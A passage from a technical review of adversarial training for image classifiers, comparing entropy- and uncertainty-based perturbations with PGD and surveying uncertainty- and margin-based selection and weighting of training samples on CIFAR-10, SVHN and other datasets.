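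This is the basis for the claim that entropy perturbations reduce clean accuracy less than loss-maximising ones. A point at $s=-1$ is on the other side of the boundary, but training still uses the original label for it. If natural images of the other class lie there, the network has to misclassify some of them. The problem grows with the perturbation limit. With a limit of 10, maximising the loss would move the input to $s=-8$, while maximising entropy would still stop at 0.

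A perturbation limit that suits one part of the data may also be too large for another. Pagliardini and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset in which the gap between the classes is narrow at one end and wide at the other. Models trained with PGD misclassified points at the narrow end if the limit was too large, and had a poor boundary at the wide end if the limit was small enough to avoid those errors. Training on entropy perturbations gave a boundary close to the maximum-margin one, even with a limit twice as large. CIFAR-10 may pose the same problem, since the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in another class varies a lot.

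However, the same behaviour makes training easier on images that the network already gets wrong, which could limit how robust the network becomes. From $s=-2$, maximising the loss would move the input to $s=-5$ and raise its loss from 2.13 to 5.01, whereas maximising entropy would move it back to the boundary and lower its loss to 0.69.

Pagliardini and colleagues also prove a convergence result for two separable classes in one dimension. They assume that each update moves the boundary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a random point between two perturbed examples, one from each class. With entropy perturbations, each update multiplies the expected gap between the boundary and the midpoint of the class means by $1-\eta/2$. Loss-based perturbations fail if the limit on their size exceeds half the distance between the means, because they swap the classes. But under the same assumptions,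 unperturbed examples would close the gap faster, multiplying it by $1-\eta$ per update. So large entropy perturbations do no lasting harm in this setting, but the theorem is no reason to expect a better boundary than ordinary training would find.

### Step size and model

Whether the search stops at the boundary depends on the step size. With steps of 0.8, the input in the example goes from 2 to 1.2 to 0.4, then alternates between −0.4 and 0.4, so its final label depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. A single step of 3 takes the input to −1, the same point it would have reached by maximising the loss.

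With more than two classes, even a perfect search can cross the boundary. Suppose one perturbation gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another gives 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The search selects the second, which changes the label, because its entropy is 1.08 nats, compared with 0.74 for the first.

Entropy perturbations can change labels. *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation* (Manunza, 2021), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, used them to attack ordinary networks. At 8/255, they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 0%. The attack used ten random restarts, which would give an image near the boundary ten chances to end on the wrong side, so the perturbed images may not have gone far past it.

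The choice of uncertainty model also affects where perturbations move the points. Manunza replaced the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In a two-dimensional test, some perturbed points then moved into empty regions instead of towards the boundary.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Pagliardini and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.08, for pixel values between 0 and 1. For each method, the table shows the network with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over limits of 0.01 and 0.03. The larger of these is just under the usual 8/255.

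| Data | Training | Training limit | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | PGD | 0.02 | – | 62.7% | 31.2% |
| | TRADES | 0.03 | – | 61.8% | 31.0% |
| | Entropy | 0.06 | – | 64.2% | 33.4% |
| | Entropy and clean | 0.05 | 80% | 64.9% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | PGD | 0.03 | 83.8% | 72.9% | 47.6% |
| | Entropy | 0.08 | 87.5% | 76.9% | 37.1% |
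| | Entropy and clean | 0.05 | 83.4% | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, no augmentation | PGD | 0.04 | – | 75.7% | 43.3% |
| | TRADES | 0.05 | 86% | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| | Entropy | 0.04 | 94% | 79.3% | 39.7% |
| | Entropy and clean | 0.05 | 93% | 79.7% | 40.3% |

The whole-number clean accuracies are calculated from reported averages of clean and robust accuracy. For the networks marked with a dash, the paper gives clean accuracy only in a graph, which shows higher clean accuracy with entropy perturbations than with PGD and TRADES throughout the range of training limits.

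Comparing methods at the same training limit favours entropy perturbations, because they often stop short of the limit. It is fairer to compare each method at its own best limit. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the best average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at a limit of 0.03 was 55.7% for entropy perturbations, 54.9% for TRADES and 52.6% for PGD. On SVHN, it was 67.1% for the entropy version that also trains on clean images, 65.2% for TRADES and 64.6% for PGD. The gains over TRADES, the better baseline, were therefore 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points on SVHN.

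The results differ with augmentation, which most competitive training recipes use. Compared with PGD, entropy perturbations raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points but lowered accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.03 by 10.5 points. They did better at 0.01. We would expect this pattern from training at a smaller effective limit. The augmented results include only one limit per method, so they don't show whether PGD training at a smaller limit would have done just as well.

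Entropy training had its clearest advantages in less standard tests. Pagliardini and colleagues trained all their Fashion-MNIST networks on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but also attacked them with $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 1.5. Accuracy was 27.5% after entropy training and 2.8% after PGD training. Under the largest $\ell_\infty$ attack, however, PGD training gave higher accuracy, at 58.3% compared with 49.6% for entropy training.

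Another experiment used only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set and perturbed the network's internal features rather than its input. Entropy perturbations raised clean accuracy from 48.2% to 52.5%, while loss-based ones lowered it to 37.3%. In this experiment, the method helped the network learn from scarce data instead of serving as a defence.

### Maximum entropy or maximum epistemic uncertainty

Manunza's thesis made the comparison that the later paper left out. It trained one set of MNIST networks on perturbations that maximise entropy and another on perturbations that maximise epistemic uncertainty. The perturbation limit was 0.1. The thesis measured epistemic uncertainty as the covariance of the class probabilities across ten networks, sampled either with dropout or from a Bayesian network that learns a distribution over each weight. This measure is therefore closer to the dropout variance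 than to mutual information.

The results were very similar for the two goals. Both kinds of training gave some robustness to PGD. The Bayesian network trained on perturbations that maximized epistemic uncertainty also had lower epistemic uncertainty on clean digits than one trained with PGD.

This is weak evidence that the choice makes no difference. The results are training curves for small networks on an easy dataset, and those networks had very little epistemic uncertainty to maximise (on the order of 0.00001 for the Bayesian network trained on clean digits). Manunza then continued with entropy alone, partly because earlier work had used it to regularise networks and partly because it needs no labels, although the epistemic score doesn't need them either.

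Similar results are plausible if the sampled networks differ by about the same amount everywhere. Suppose two networks give logits of $s+1$ and $s-1$. Their mutual information rises from 0.050 nats at $s=2$ to a peak of 0.111 nats at the decision boundary, $s=0$, so both searches stop there.

Entropy and mutual information can peak at different points if the networks diverge as the input moves. Suppose both networks initially give the input a logit of 2. For each unit of movement, the first network's logit falls by 2 and the second's stays the same. After two units, the logits are −2 and 2, the averaged probability is 0.50, entropy is at its maximum and mutual information is 0.328 nats. After three units, mutual information has risen to 0.460 nats and the averaged prediction has crossed the boundary. A search for maximum epistemic uncertainty would continue past the boundary, so it may lose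 the property that was supposed to protect clean accuracy. This fits the earlier argument by Tuna and colleagues that dropout uncertainty can peak beyond the boundary.

On CIFAR-10, Manunza tested only the entropy version, with five dropout samples per step:

| Test at 8/255 | PGD training | Maximum-entropy training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% ± 6 | 88% ± 4 |
| PGD attack, 50 steps | 49% ± 6 | 46% ± 6 |
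| Entropy attack, 50 steps | 76% ± 1 | 60% ± 2 |

The intervals for clean accuracy and for accuracy under PGD overlap, so the table doesn't establish a better trade-off. The clearest difference is that the network trained on entropy perturbations was less accurate under an entropy attack than the network trained on PGD. Manunza explains that entropy training in effect uses smaller perturbations. PGD training probably pushes the decision boundary far enough away that an entropy attack often can't reach it.

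Entropy perturbations were more useful in fast training, where each perturbation takes a single step. Networks trained on single-step loss-based attacks can suddenly lose nearly all their accuracy against PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In Manunza's CIFAR-10 experiments, this happened with loss-based perturbations after about 4,700 updates. Accuracy also fell with entropy perturbations, but later and less severely.

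The thesis also shows that these results depend on the uncertainty model. With a Gaussian process and spectral normalisation (a constraint on how much each layer can stretch distances), PGD training was slightly more robust than entropy training, which had sudden drops in accuracy. Without that constraint, entropy training was stable and overtook PGD training after about 60 of the 100 epochs, when PGD training had begun to overfit. Entropy training had higher clean accuracy in both cases.

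### Teaching an ensemble to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, did target mutual information, but their aim was to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than to classify attacked ones. They train five dropout networks together. The perturbation takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that *lowers* mutual information, and the loss then teaches the ensemble to raise it at the resulting point:

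$$L(x,y) + \beta\left(\frac{I(x')-I(x)}{\log C} - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss on the clean image $x$, $x'$ is the perturbed image, $I$ is mutual information and $C$ is the number of classes. The step size is random, up to $\epsilon_{\max}=0.02$, and $\beta$ is 5. The second term encourages mutual information to rise in proportion to the perturbation's size. For example, with ten classes and a step of 0.01, the target is a rise of 1.15 nats, half the maximum.

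This goal conflicts with the usual aim of adversarial training. A robust classifier should still predict the label confidently after a change of 0.02 (about 5/255), whereas this ensemble learns to treat the changed input as extremely unfamiliar. The ensemble might be useful for rejecting attacks on the label, but Everett and colleagues didn't test that.

They measured detection only at false positive rates of up to 1%, where a detector could be useful even when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Their score is a rescaled area under that part of the ROC curve. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a score of $a$ corresponds to an average detection rate of about $2a-1$. The "attacked" columns show results when the same kind of single step lowers the mutual information of the unfamiliar images.

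| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Epistemic training | Ordinary, attacked | Epistemic training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / random noise | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet subset / Adaptiope | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

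The first three rows show large gains. An ordinary ensemble trained on digits barely detected random noise at these false positive rates, and epistemic training fixed this. Training on attacks against the label didn't have the same effect. For example, it raised the score on MNIST against Fashion-MNIST only from 0.62 to 0.65. So the improvement must come from the uncertainty target, not from adversarial training in general.

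The gains mostly disappear on harder images. For the ImageNet subset against Adaptiope, a collection of product images, the score stayed close to chance. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the score fell, with the average detection rate dropping from about 50% to 36%. Epistemic training also lowered label accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet subset.

The score under attack in the CIFAR-10 row is suspicious because the attack was meant to make unfamiliar images harder to detect, but it raised the score from 0.68 to 0.84. The ensemble had trained against this same step and probably learned to respond to it with higher mutual information. An attack with several smaller steps might still succeed. Everett and colleagues left such attacks to future work, so the high scores under attack don't yet show that the detector is robust.

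### Lowering confidence everywhere

Other methods change how confident the network is, whatever the perturbation was optimised for. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied two of them in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Entropy maximisation rewards spread-out predictions by subtracting $\lambda H$ from the loss, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction and $\lambda$ is a weight. Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the right label to the others. With their CIFAR-10 setting, the target is 0.334 for the right class and 0.074 for each of the other nine.

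Despite their similar names, entropy maximisation and maximum-entropy perturbations have opposite effects on the network. The perturbations find inputs for which the network's predictions are uncertain, and training then makes those predictions more confident. Entropy maximisation makes predictions less confident on all training inputs. Neither method distinguishes ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. The smoothed target alone has an entropy of 2.10 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30, so a network that fits it would make almost completely uncertain predictions even for the clearest photograph.

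Jin and colleagues tested both methods with and without adversarial training. The Carlini-Wagner column is for PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares raw scores instead of probabilities.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps, 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner, 40 steps, 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation only | 94.7% | 37.5% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
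| Label smoothing only | 95.2% | 46.1% | 6.3% | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| PGD training | 86.5% | 48.9% | 43.0% | 43.6% | 10.3% |
| PGD with entropy maximisation | 87.9% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 44.5% | 19.6% |
| PGD with label smoothing | 88.3% | 53.2% | 44.8% | 43.8% | 18.3% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 51.4% | 46.7% | 45.8% | 15.3% |

Without adversarial training, the apparent robustness nearly vanished when the attack took 40 steps instead of 10. Attacks transferred from another network also worked better than direct ones, leaving the network with entropy maximisation only 13.3% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 37.5% under the direct 10-step attack. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack must have been following misleading gradients.

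Combined with PGD training, both methods improved clean accuracy and robustness, though part of the robustness gain may still be an artefact. At 8/255, entropy maximisation added 2.9 points against 40-step PGD but only 0.9 against the Carlini-Wagner version, and label smoothing added 1.8 and 0.1 points respectively. The gains at 16/255 are more convincing because entropy maximisation also added 7.1 points against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

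Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, examine robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as adversarial training continues. They found that the last network in a training run was more certain about its own attacked training images than the network with the best test result. They measure certainty as the variance of the logits across classes within one network, which does not capture disagreement between networks.

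Their method first adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces this variance, then generates new adversarial examples from the adjusted network and trains on those. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness with several kinds of adversarial training. They also prove, for a linear classifier on artificial data, that less certain examples give a more robust classifier after one update. High certainty could be merely a symptom of overfitting, because a network that has memorised its training images will classify attacked versions of them correctly and confidently. The gains from reducing certainty are better evidence that it affects robustness.

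### What later work adds

Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, use "uncertainty" in yet another sense, to mean the spread of possible adversarial features around the one that PGD finds. Their method samples variations in the mean and variance of each feature channel, keeps those that change the prediction most, and uses them to guide the next samples. They report better clean and robust accuracy than existing methods on four benchmarks. But choosing the largest change in the prediction is closer to maximising the loss than to maximising entropy, so these results don't support stopping at the boundary.

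Two results from 2026 come closer to testing the original idea, and the evidence is mixed. Evidential adversarial training also searches for perturbations without using the label, but an ordinary loss-based attack worked about as well in place of that search, which suggests that a label-free objective adds little by itself. The underconfidence training of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues is more encouraging. Its perturbations lower confidence without moving inputs across the decision boundary, yet the trained models also held up well against misclassification attacks.

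Neither result repeats the 2022 comparison on a modern network. Its gains came from ResNet18 networks trained without augmentation, and adding augmentation alone turned the advantage at 0.03 into a clear loss. Today's most robust CIFAR-10 networks are much larger and train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which could well have the same effect.

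## Choosing the training samples that matter most for robustness

A trainer can also keep the usual loss-maximising perturbation and use uncertainty to decide which images to perturb. Researchers call this selective adversarial training, and its main advantage is that it takes less compute than perturbing every image. If the trainer perturbed only 30% of each batch and used the other images unchanged, a training iteration with a 10-step attack would take 3.4 times as much compute as one without an attack, instead of nine times, assuming that choosing the images took no compute.

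Many images seem to need little protection. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and moved each training image along the direction that a 50-step PGD attack had found. About 20% of the images changed label within the perturbation limit, and about 5% within a third of it. About half kept their label at twice the limit, and 14% kept it however far they moved. Some of these distances may be overestimates, because another direction might have reached the decision boundary sooner. Li and Spratling attribute the unevenness to the training objective, which is an average and so can fall even if some images become more vulnerable, as long as others improve by more.

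### What it means for a sample to matter

The most direct measure of an image's importance is how much robust accuracy falls without it. If $R(D)$ is the expected robust accuracy of a network trained on a dataset $D$, the importance of image $i$ is

$$R(D) - R(D \setminus \{i\})$$

For CIFAR-10, measuring this exactly would take 50,000 extra training runs, and most of the differences would be far smaller than the variation between random seeds. The effect of removing one image is also a poor guide to the effect of removing several. If two images are near-duplicates, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both might. Selective adversarial training also still trains on the clean versions of the images it doesn't attack, so an image can be essential for learning its class even if training on an attacked version of it adds no benefit.

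Researchers therefore use proxies that they can compute for one image at a time. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) measures vulnerability by the margin, the distance to the decision boundary, and points out that ordinary adversarial training doesn't act on margins directly. Since the exact distance is hard to compute for a neural network, many methods use the logit margin instead:

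$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x)$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the raw score for class $j$ and $y$ is the correct label. The logit margin is positive when the network is right, but it does not measure the distance to the decision boundary. An image with a logit margin of 6 reaches the boundary after a perturbation of 0.02 if the margin falls by 300 per unit of perturbation. An image with a logit margin of 1 does not reach it until 0.05 if the margin falls by 20 per unit.

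Adversarial loss, the loss on the attacked image, takes this slope into account, but it is also high for images the network already misclassified before the attack. Li and Spratling therefore subtract the clean loss and call the difference adversarial vulnerability. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the labelled class from 0.95 to 0.30 for one image and from 0.10 to 0.05 for another. The second has the higher adversarial loss (3.00 against 1.20), but the first has the larger increase (1.15 against 0.69). Choosing by adversarial loss would favour the second image, even if its loss is high only because it is mislabelled.

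Uncertainty scores don't use the label at all, so they can disagree with every one of these measures.

### Three images, four rankings

Suppose an ensemble sorts images into two classes. For the first image, every model gives each class a probability of 0.5. For the second, half the models give the right label a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. For the third, every model gives the right label 0.99, but a small perturbation can change the prediction quickly. The attack can move each input value by 0.03, and it lowers every model's logit by 10 per unit of input change for the first two images and by 200 for the third.

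| Image | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Distance to the boundary | Rise in loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models at 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Models split | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.01 |
| All confident, small margin | 0.056 | 0 | 0.023 | 1.61 |

The distances and losses are for the averaged prediction. The first two images tie for the highest entropy, the second has the highest mutual information, and the third has the largest rise in loss. Ranking by distance would put the first two ahead of the third, because their predictions are evenly split and so lie exactly on the boundary. But a method that considers only images the network already classifies correctly would skip those two and select the third by its margin.

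The attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one only for the third image, yet that image has zero mutual information and by far the lowest entropy. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of image is possible, because a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point while its scores change arbitrarily fast nearby. The proof doesn't show how common such images are in trained networks, and scores can change fast without changing the label.

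The trainer can find the third image by computing mutual information after the attack. Suppose the logit falls by 100 per unit in half the models and by 300 in the other half. The models make identical predictions on the clean image, so mutual information is zero there. They disagree about nearby images, however, and on the attacked image the right label has a probability of 0.83 in the first half and 0.01 in the second, so mutual information is 0.42 nats.

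### Why the kind of uncertainty should matter

The first two images give one reason to separate the uncertainties. Selecting samples by entropy would give as much attack compute to the ambiguous image as to the one the models disagree on, even though more training can resolve only the disagreement. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the expected reduction in uncertainty from observing new data, which seems to be what a trainer should maximise.

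Adversarial training on ambiguous images may do harm. It teaches the network to give an image's recorded label to every input within the perturbation limit of that image. If similar images have a different label, the network can fit both labels only by bending its decision boundary tightly around individual images. It then memorises labels and leaves small margins between classes.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, give some evidence for this. For each attacked training image, they kept a running average, over training, of the probability the network gave to the right label. Images with a low average often look confusing to people too. Halfway through training a CIFAR-10 network, they changed the weight of the 30% of images with the lowest averages in the ordinary classification loss. Raising the weight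 from 1 to 1.5 improved clean test accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The same changes to the 30% with the highest averages had little effect.

That loss of accuracy suggests that many hard images contain useful information. A low average can't distinguish them from ambiguous or mislabelled images. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) explains when they can be distinguished. If many similar images share one label, an image with a different label is probably mislabelled. If many similar images are divided between two labels, no single label is clearly wrong. If there are only a few similar images and their labels differ, the data alone can't show whether one is mislabelled or a rare, valid case. George and colleagues note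 that rare cases provide the last few percent of test accuracy in the best classifiers.

Mutual information has an advantage over loss in regions that the training data covers well. Models that haven't memorised a mislabelled image of a dog will all classify it as a dog, so its loss is high but its mutual information is low. In sparse regions, mutual information may be high for both rare and mislabelled images, so choosing samples by it could select both.

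Adversarial training also differs from active learning in that the labels are already known, and the models have usually trained on them. The members of an ensemble that has memorised an image will agree on its label, even if the label is wrong. A score for choosing training images should therefore either come from models that haven't trained on the image or measure disagreement on its attacked version.

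### Can clean-image uncertainty predict vulnerability?

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) comes closest to testing whether uncertainty about a clean image predicts how easy it is to attack. For each image, Raina and Gales measured the smallest single-step perturbation that changed the prediction. They called the image attackable if that perturbation's size was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39. They trained small detectors to predict these categories from the internal features of three networks, averaged the detectors' outputs, and tested the result on new images and a fourth network.

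For comparison, they used the confidence of the fourth network and the average confidence of the other three. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that belong to the category with the share of the category that the method flags.

| Category | Data | Target network's confidence | Other networks' confidence | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
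| Attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| Robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |

Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the decision boundary. The CIFAR-100 results support this, especially for robust images. On CIFAR-10, however, the target network's confidence beat the detector in both categories. The detector was much better than confidence at finding images that were robust for all four networks, with an F1 of 0.251 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.090 or less. But protecting one network requires knowing which images are vulnerable for that network.

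The high F1 scores for attackable images aren't strong evidence that any of the methods works well. If 53% of images are attackable, a method that flags every image has an F1 of 0.69. When the task was to find CIFAR-100 images that were attackable only for the target network, all three methods scored 0.018, which is consistent with none of them doing better than flagging nearly every image.

The experiment also doesn't test the premise about epistemic uncertainty, because confidence reflects total uncertainty. Averaging the confidence of three networks doesn't measure their disagreement either. If each network were 99% sure of a different class, the average would still be 99%. All four networks had ordinary training, so confidence might behave differently in a robust network.

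Another of their results may matter more for choosing samples. Ranking images by the smallest successful perturbation gave much the same order for different attacks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84 between the single-step attack and PGD. A trainer could therefore estimate vulnerability directly with an attack that needs little compute. An ensemble score requires several trained networks, so it would be worth using only if it captured something this estimate misses.

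Adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns from a robust teacher's predictions, also provides evidence for measuring uncertainty on attacked images. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) weights the training images by the teacher's entropy. On CIFAR-10, the student was more robust when that entropy was measured on attacked images rather than clean ones. The entropy on attacked images also predicted whether an attack on the student would transfer to the teacher, with an AUROC of 0.772. Entropy here is again the total uncertainty of one network, but the results fit the example of the third image, where the clean prediction gave no warning.

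### Attacking only part of each batch

Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, choose samples by their loss. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a set of clean images and run PGD on all of them.
2. Pass the clean and the attacked images through the network and compute a score based on the cross-entropy loss for each.
3. Keep the half with the highest scores and update the network on those alone.

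On CIFAR-10, training on half of each batch gave about the same robust accuracy as training on all of it, and slightly higher clean accuracy. The method also beat a random choice of clean and attacked images, mainly on clean accuracy. But total training time fell only from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds, or about 2%, because the method attacks every image before choosing which to train on. Mendonça and colleagues tested robustness only with a 20-step PGD attack.

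It isn't certain that the method selects by loss. For each class, the printed score takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the network's outputs and subtracts that class's entry in the label vector, then adds the results over the classes. The label vector is 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, so the label changes every image's score by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking. This may be a misprint, but Mendonça and colleagues also report that after a few epochs the selection shifted from attacked images towards clean ones. That would be odd for a ranking by loss, since PGD is supposed to raise each image's loss.

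Choosing before the attack saves much more. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, report robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that matches or exceeds full PGD training, with up to 50% less adversarial computation. In one version, the chance of selecting an image is proportional to

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|\text{margin}(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For three images with margins of 0.1, 1 and 10, the chances of being drawn first are about 90%, 9% and 1%. Ye and colleagues use the absolute value of the margin, so an image that the network gets badly wrong is as unlikely to be chosen as one that it gets clearly right. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) keeps the sign and counts the most negative margins as the most vulnerable. The choice matters for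 mislabelled images, which often have large negative margins. The absolute value avoids them, while the signed margin puts them first.

With two classes, the absolute logit margin of a single network determines its entropy, so selecting images by margin is the same as selecting them by entropy. Neither method can distinguish an ambiguous image from one on which the network is merely poorly trained.

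A second version by Ye and colleagues selects images whose gradients point in the same direction as the batch's dominant gradient. This probably favours typical images, whereas selecting by epistemic uncertainty should favour unusual ones.

Margin selection has also worked beyond small datasets. In *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, Feng, Fan and Sun (2025) use a margin-based score to filter the data for fast adversarial training, which already reduces the computation needed to generate attacks. They report that their method is up to 76% more efficient than the best existing fast methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with higher clean and robust accuracy. This is the strongest reported result for margin selection. Earlier, *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) attacked only a subset of images identified as prone to attack and reported comparable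 accuracy in less time.

Asante and colleagues try to find images like the third one in the table. They apply a random augmentation $T$, such as a flip, a crop or the erasure of a patch, and measure how much the raw scores change relative to the image:

$$s(x) = \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(T(x)) \rVert_2}{\lVert x - T(x) \rVert_2 + \eta}$$

The constant $\eta$ keeps the denominator above zero. They then run PGD only on the images with the highest scores. Across four datasets, they report robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of existing methods while attacking only 20–30% of each batch. They also report the shortest training time of the adversarial methods compared.

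Their theoretical justification is weaker than these results. They prove that $s(x)$ never exceeds the steepest change within a neighbourhood of the image, but only if the augmented image lies in that neighbourhood. A flipped photograph is usually far outside the 8/255 limit, so $s(x)$ mostly measures sensitivity to other kinds of change. It also rises if all the raw scores increase by the same amount, which changes neither the probabilities nor the label. If the method selects vulnerable images well, it is probably because images that are sensitive to augmentation also tend to be sensitive to attacks.

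*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Yang, Peracchio and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to recognise a weakly pumping heart from children's electrocardiograms (ECGs). In each iteration, it perturbs the 30% of recordings with the highest predictive entropy. An autoencoder turns each recording into a code, and the attack changes the code so that the decoded signal still resembles a real ECG.

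Yang and colleagues tested selection on patients with pacemakers, for whom the task is especially hard. At the main diagnostic threshold, the AUROC for detecting the heart condition was 0.73 with selection and 0.69 when they perturbed every recording. The gains at two other thresholds were 0.03 and 0.02. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. They also can't be attributed to entropy, because there was no control that used a random 30% of the recordings. Only 2.7% of the recordings show the condition at the main threshold, so entropy selection may have helped by including more of these rare cases.

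The tests also used unattacked ECGs. They support entropy selection for its intended purpose, learning from scarce data, but they aren't evidence about robust accuracy.

### Whether hard or easy samples deserve more weight

A trainer can also attack every image and give some more weight, instead of leaving images out. This saves no compute, but it should help a network that can't fit every attacked image equally well. Two influential methods give more weight to hard images. As Li and Spratling describe it, MART penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, and multiplies the penalty by one minus the probability of the right label on the clean image. The penalty for an image with a probability of 0.3 gets seven times the weight of the penalty for one with 0.9. GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to change the predicted label and gives more weight to images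 that need fewer.

Neither method's weights depend on why an image is hard. MART gives an ambiguous image a weight of about 0.5, even if the network has nothing left to learn about it. GAIRAT may give the same image its highest weight, because an attack needs hardly any steps to push an image on the boundary into the wrong class.

The reported gains may shrink under stronger attacks. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) discusses the finding that methods of this kind tend to give high-entropy predictions, which makes them vulnerable. For example, a network might give three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 after a PGD attack, with the correct class first. The image counts as robust, but a slightly stronger attack could change the predicted label. Evaluating with PGD alone would then overstate the gain. Ge and colleagues also find that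 robust overfitting is worse with MART and GAIRAT than with TRADES.

Entropy-weighted adversarial training multiplies each image's loss by one plus the entropy of its attacked version, relative to the batch average. It uses total uncertainty to find images that the network still classifies after an attack, but only by a narrow margin. *One-vs-the-Rest* argues that the logit margin is a better criterion and proves that its loss raises margins more effectively than weighted cross-entropy. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that its weights improve training without reducing performance against stronger attacks.

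Ge and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about which images to emphasise. They trained with TRADES and varied the weight of its consistency term from image to image. Raising the weight for the easiest 30% of images improved robustness with less loss of clean accuracy than raising it for the hardest 30%. Lowering it for the hardest images improved clean accuracy and reduced robustness only slightly.

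However, the weight rose from 6 to 18 for the easy images and only from 6 to 8 for the hard ones. Ge and colleagues chose the larger range to make the effects comparable. Each unit of weight therefore had less effect on the easy images, but raising their weight improved robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

The method ranks all training images by the running average and raises the consistency weight linearly from the hardest image to the easiest. For single-step training, it varies the size of the perturbation instead. The table shows the single-step results, including those against AutoAttack. GradAlign is a method for preventing catastrophic overfitting.

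| Data | Training | Clean accuracy, original → updated | AutoAttack, original → updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FastAT | 76.13% → 89.22% | 38.94% → 37.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | GradAlign | 75.96% → 76.50% | 38.41% → 40.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | FastAT | 48.47% → 61.29% | 16.93% → 16.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | GradAlign | 48.65% → 49.78% | 17.03% → 17.38% |
| Tiny ImageNet | FastAT | 34.72% → 61.03% | 9.64% → 11.92% |
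| Tiny ImageNet | GradAlign | 35.54% → 53.36% | 11.28% → 12.61% |

The extra computation is negligible, and the updated version of FastAT no longer collapses during training. Gains under AutoAttack in four of the six rows suggest that the benefits of treating individual images better can hold under a strong attack. But all these networks are far less robust than networks trained with multi-step attacks. For multi-step training, the main comparison of clean and robust accuracy uses a 20-step PGD attack.

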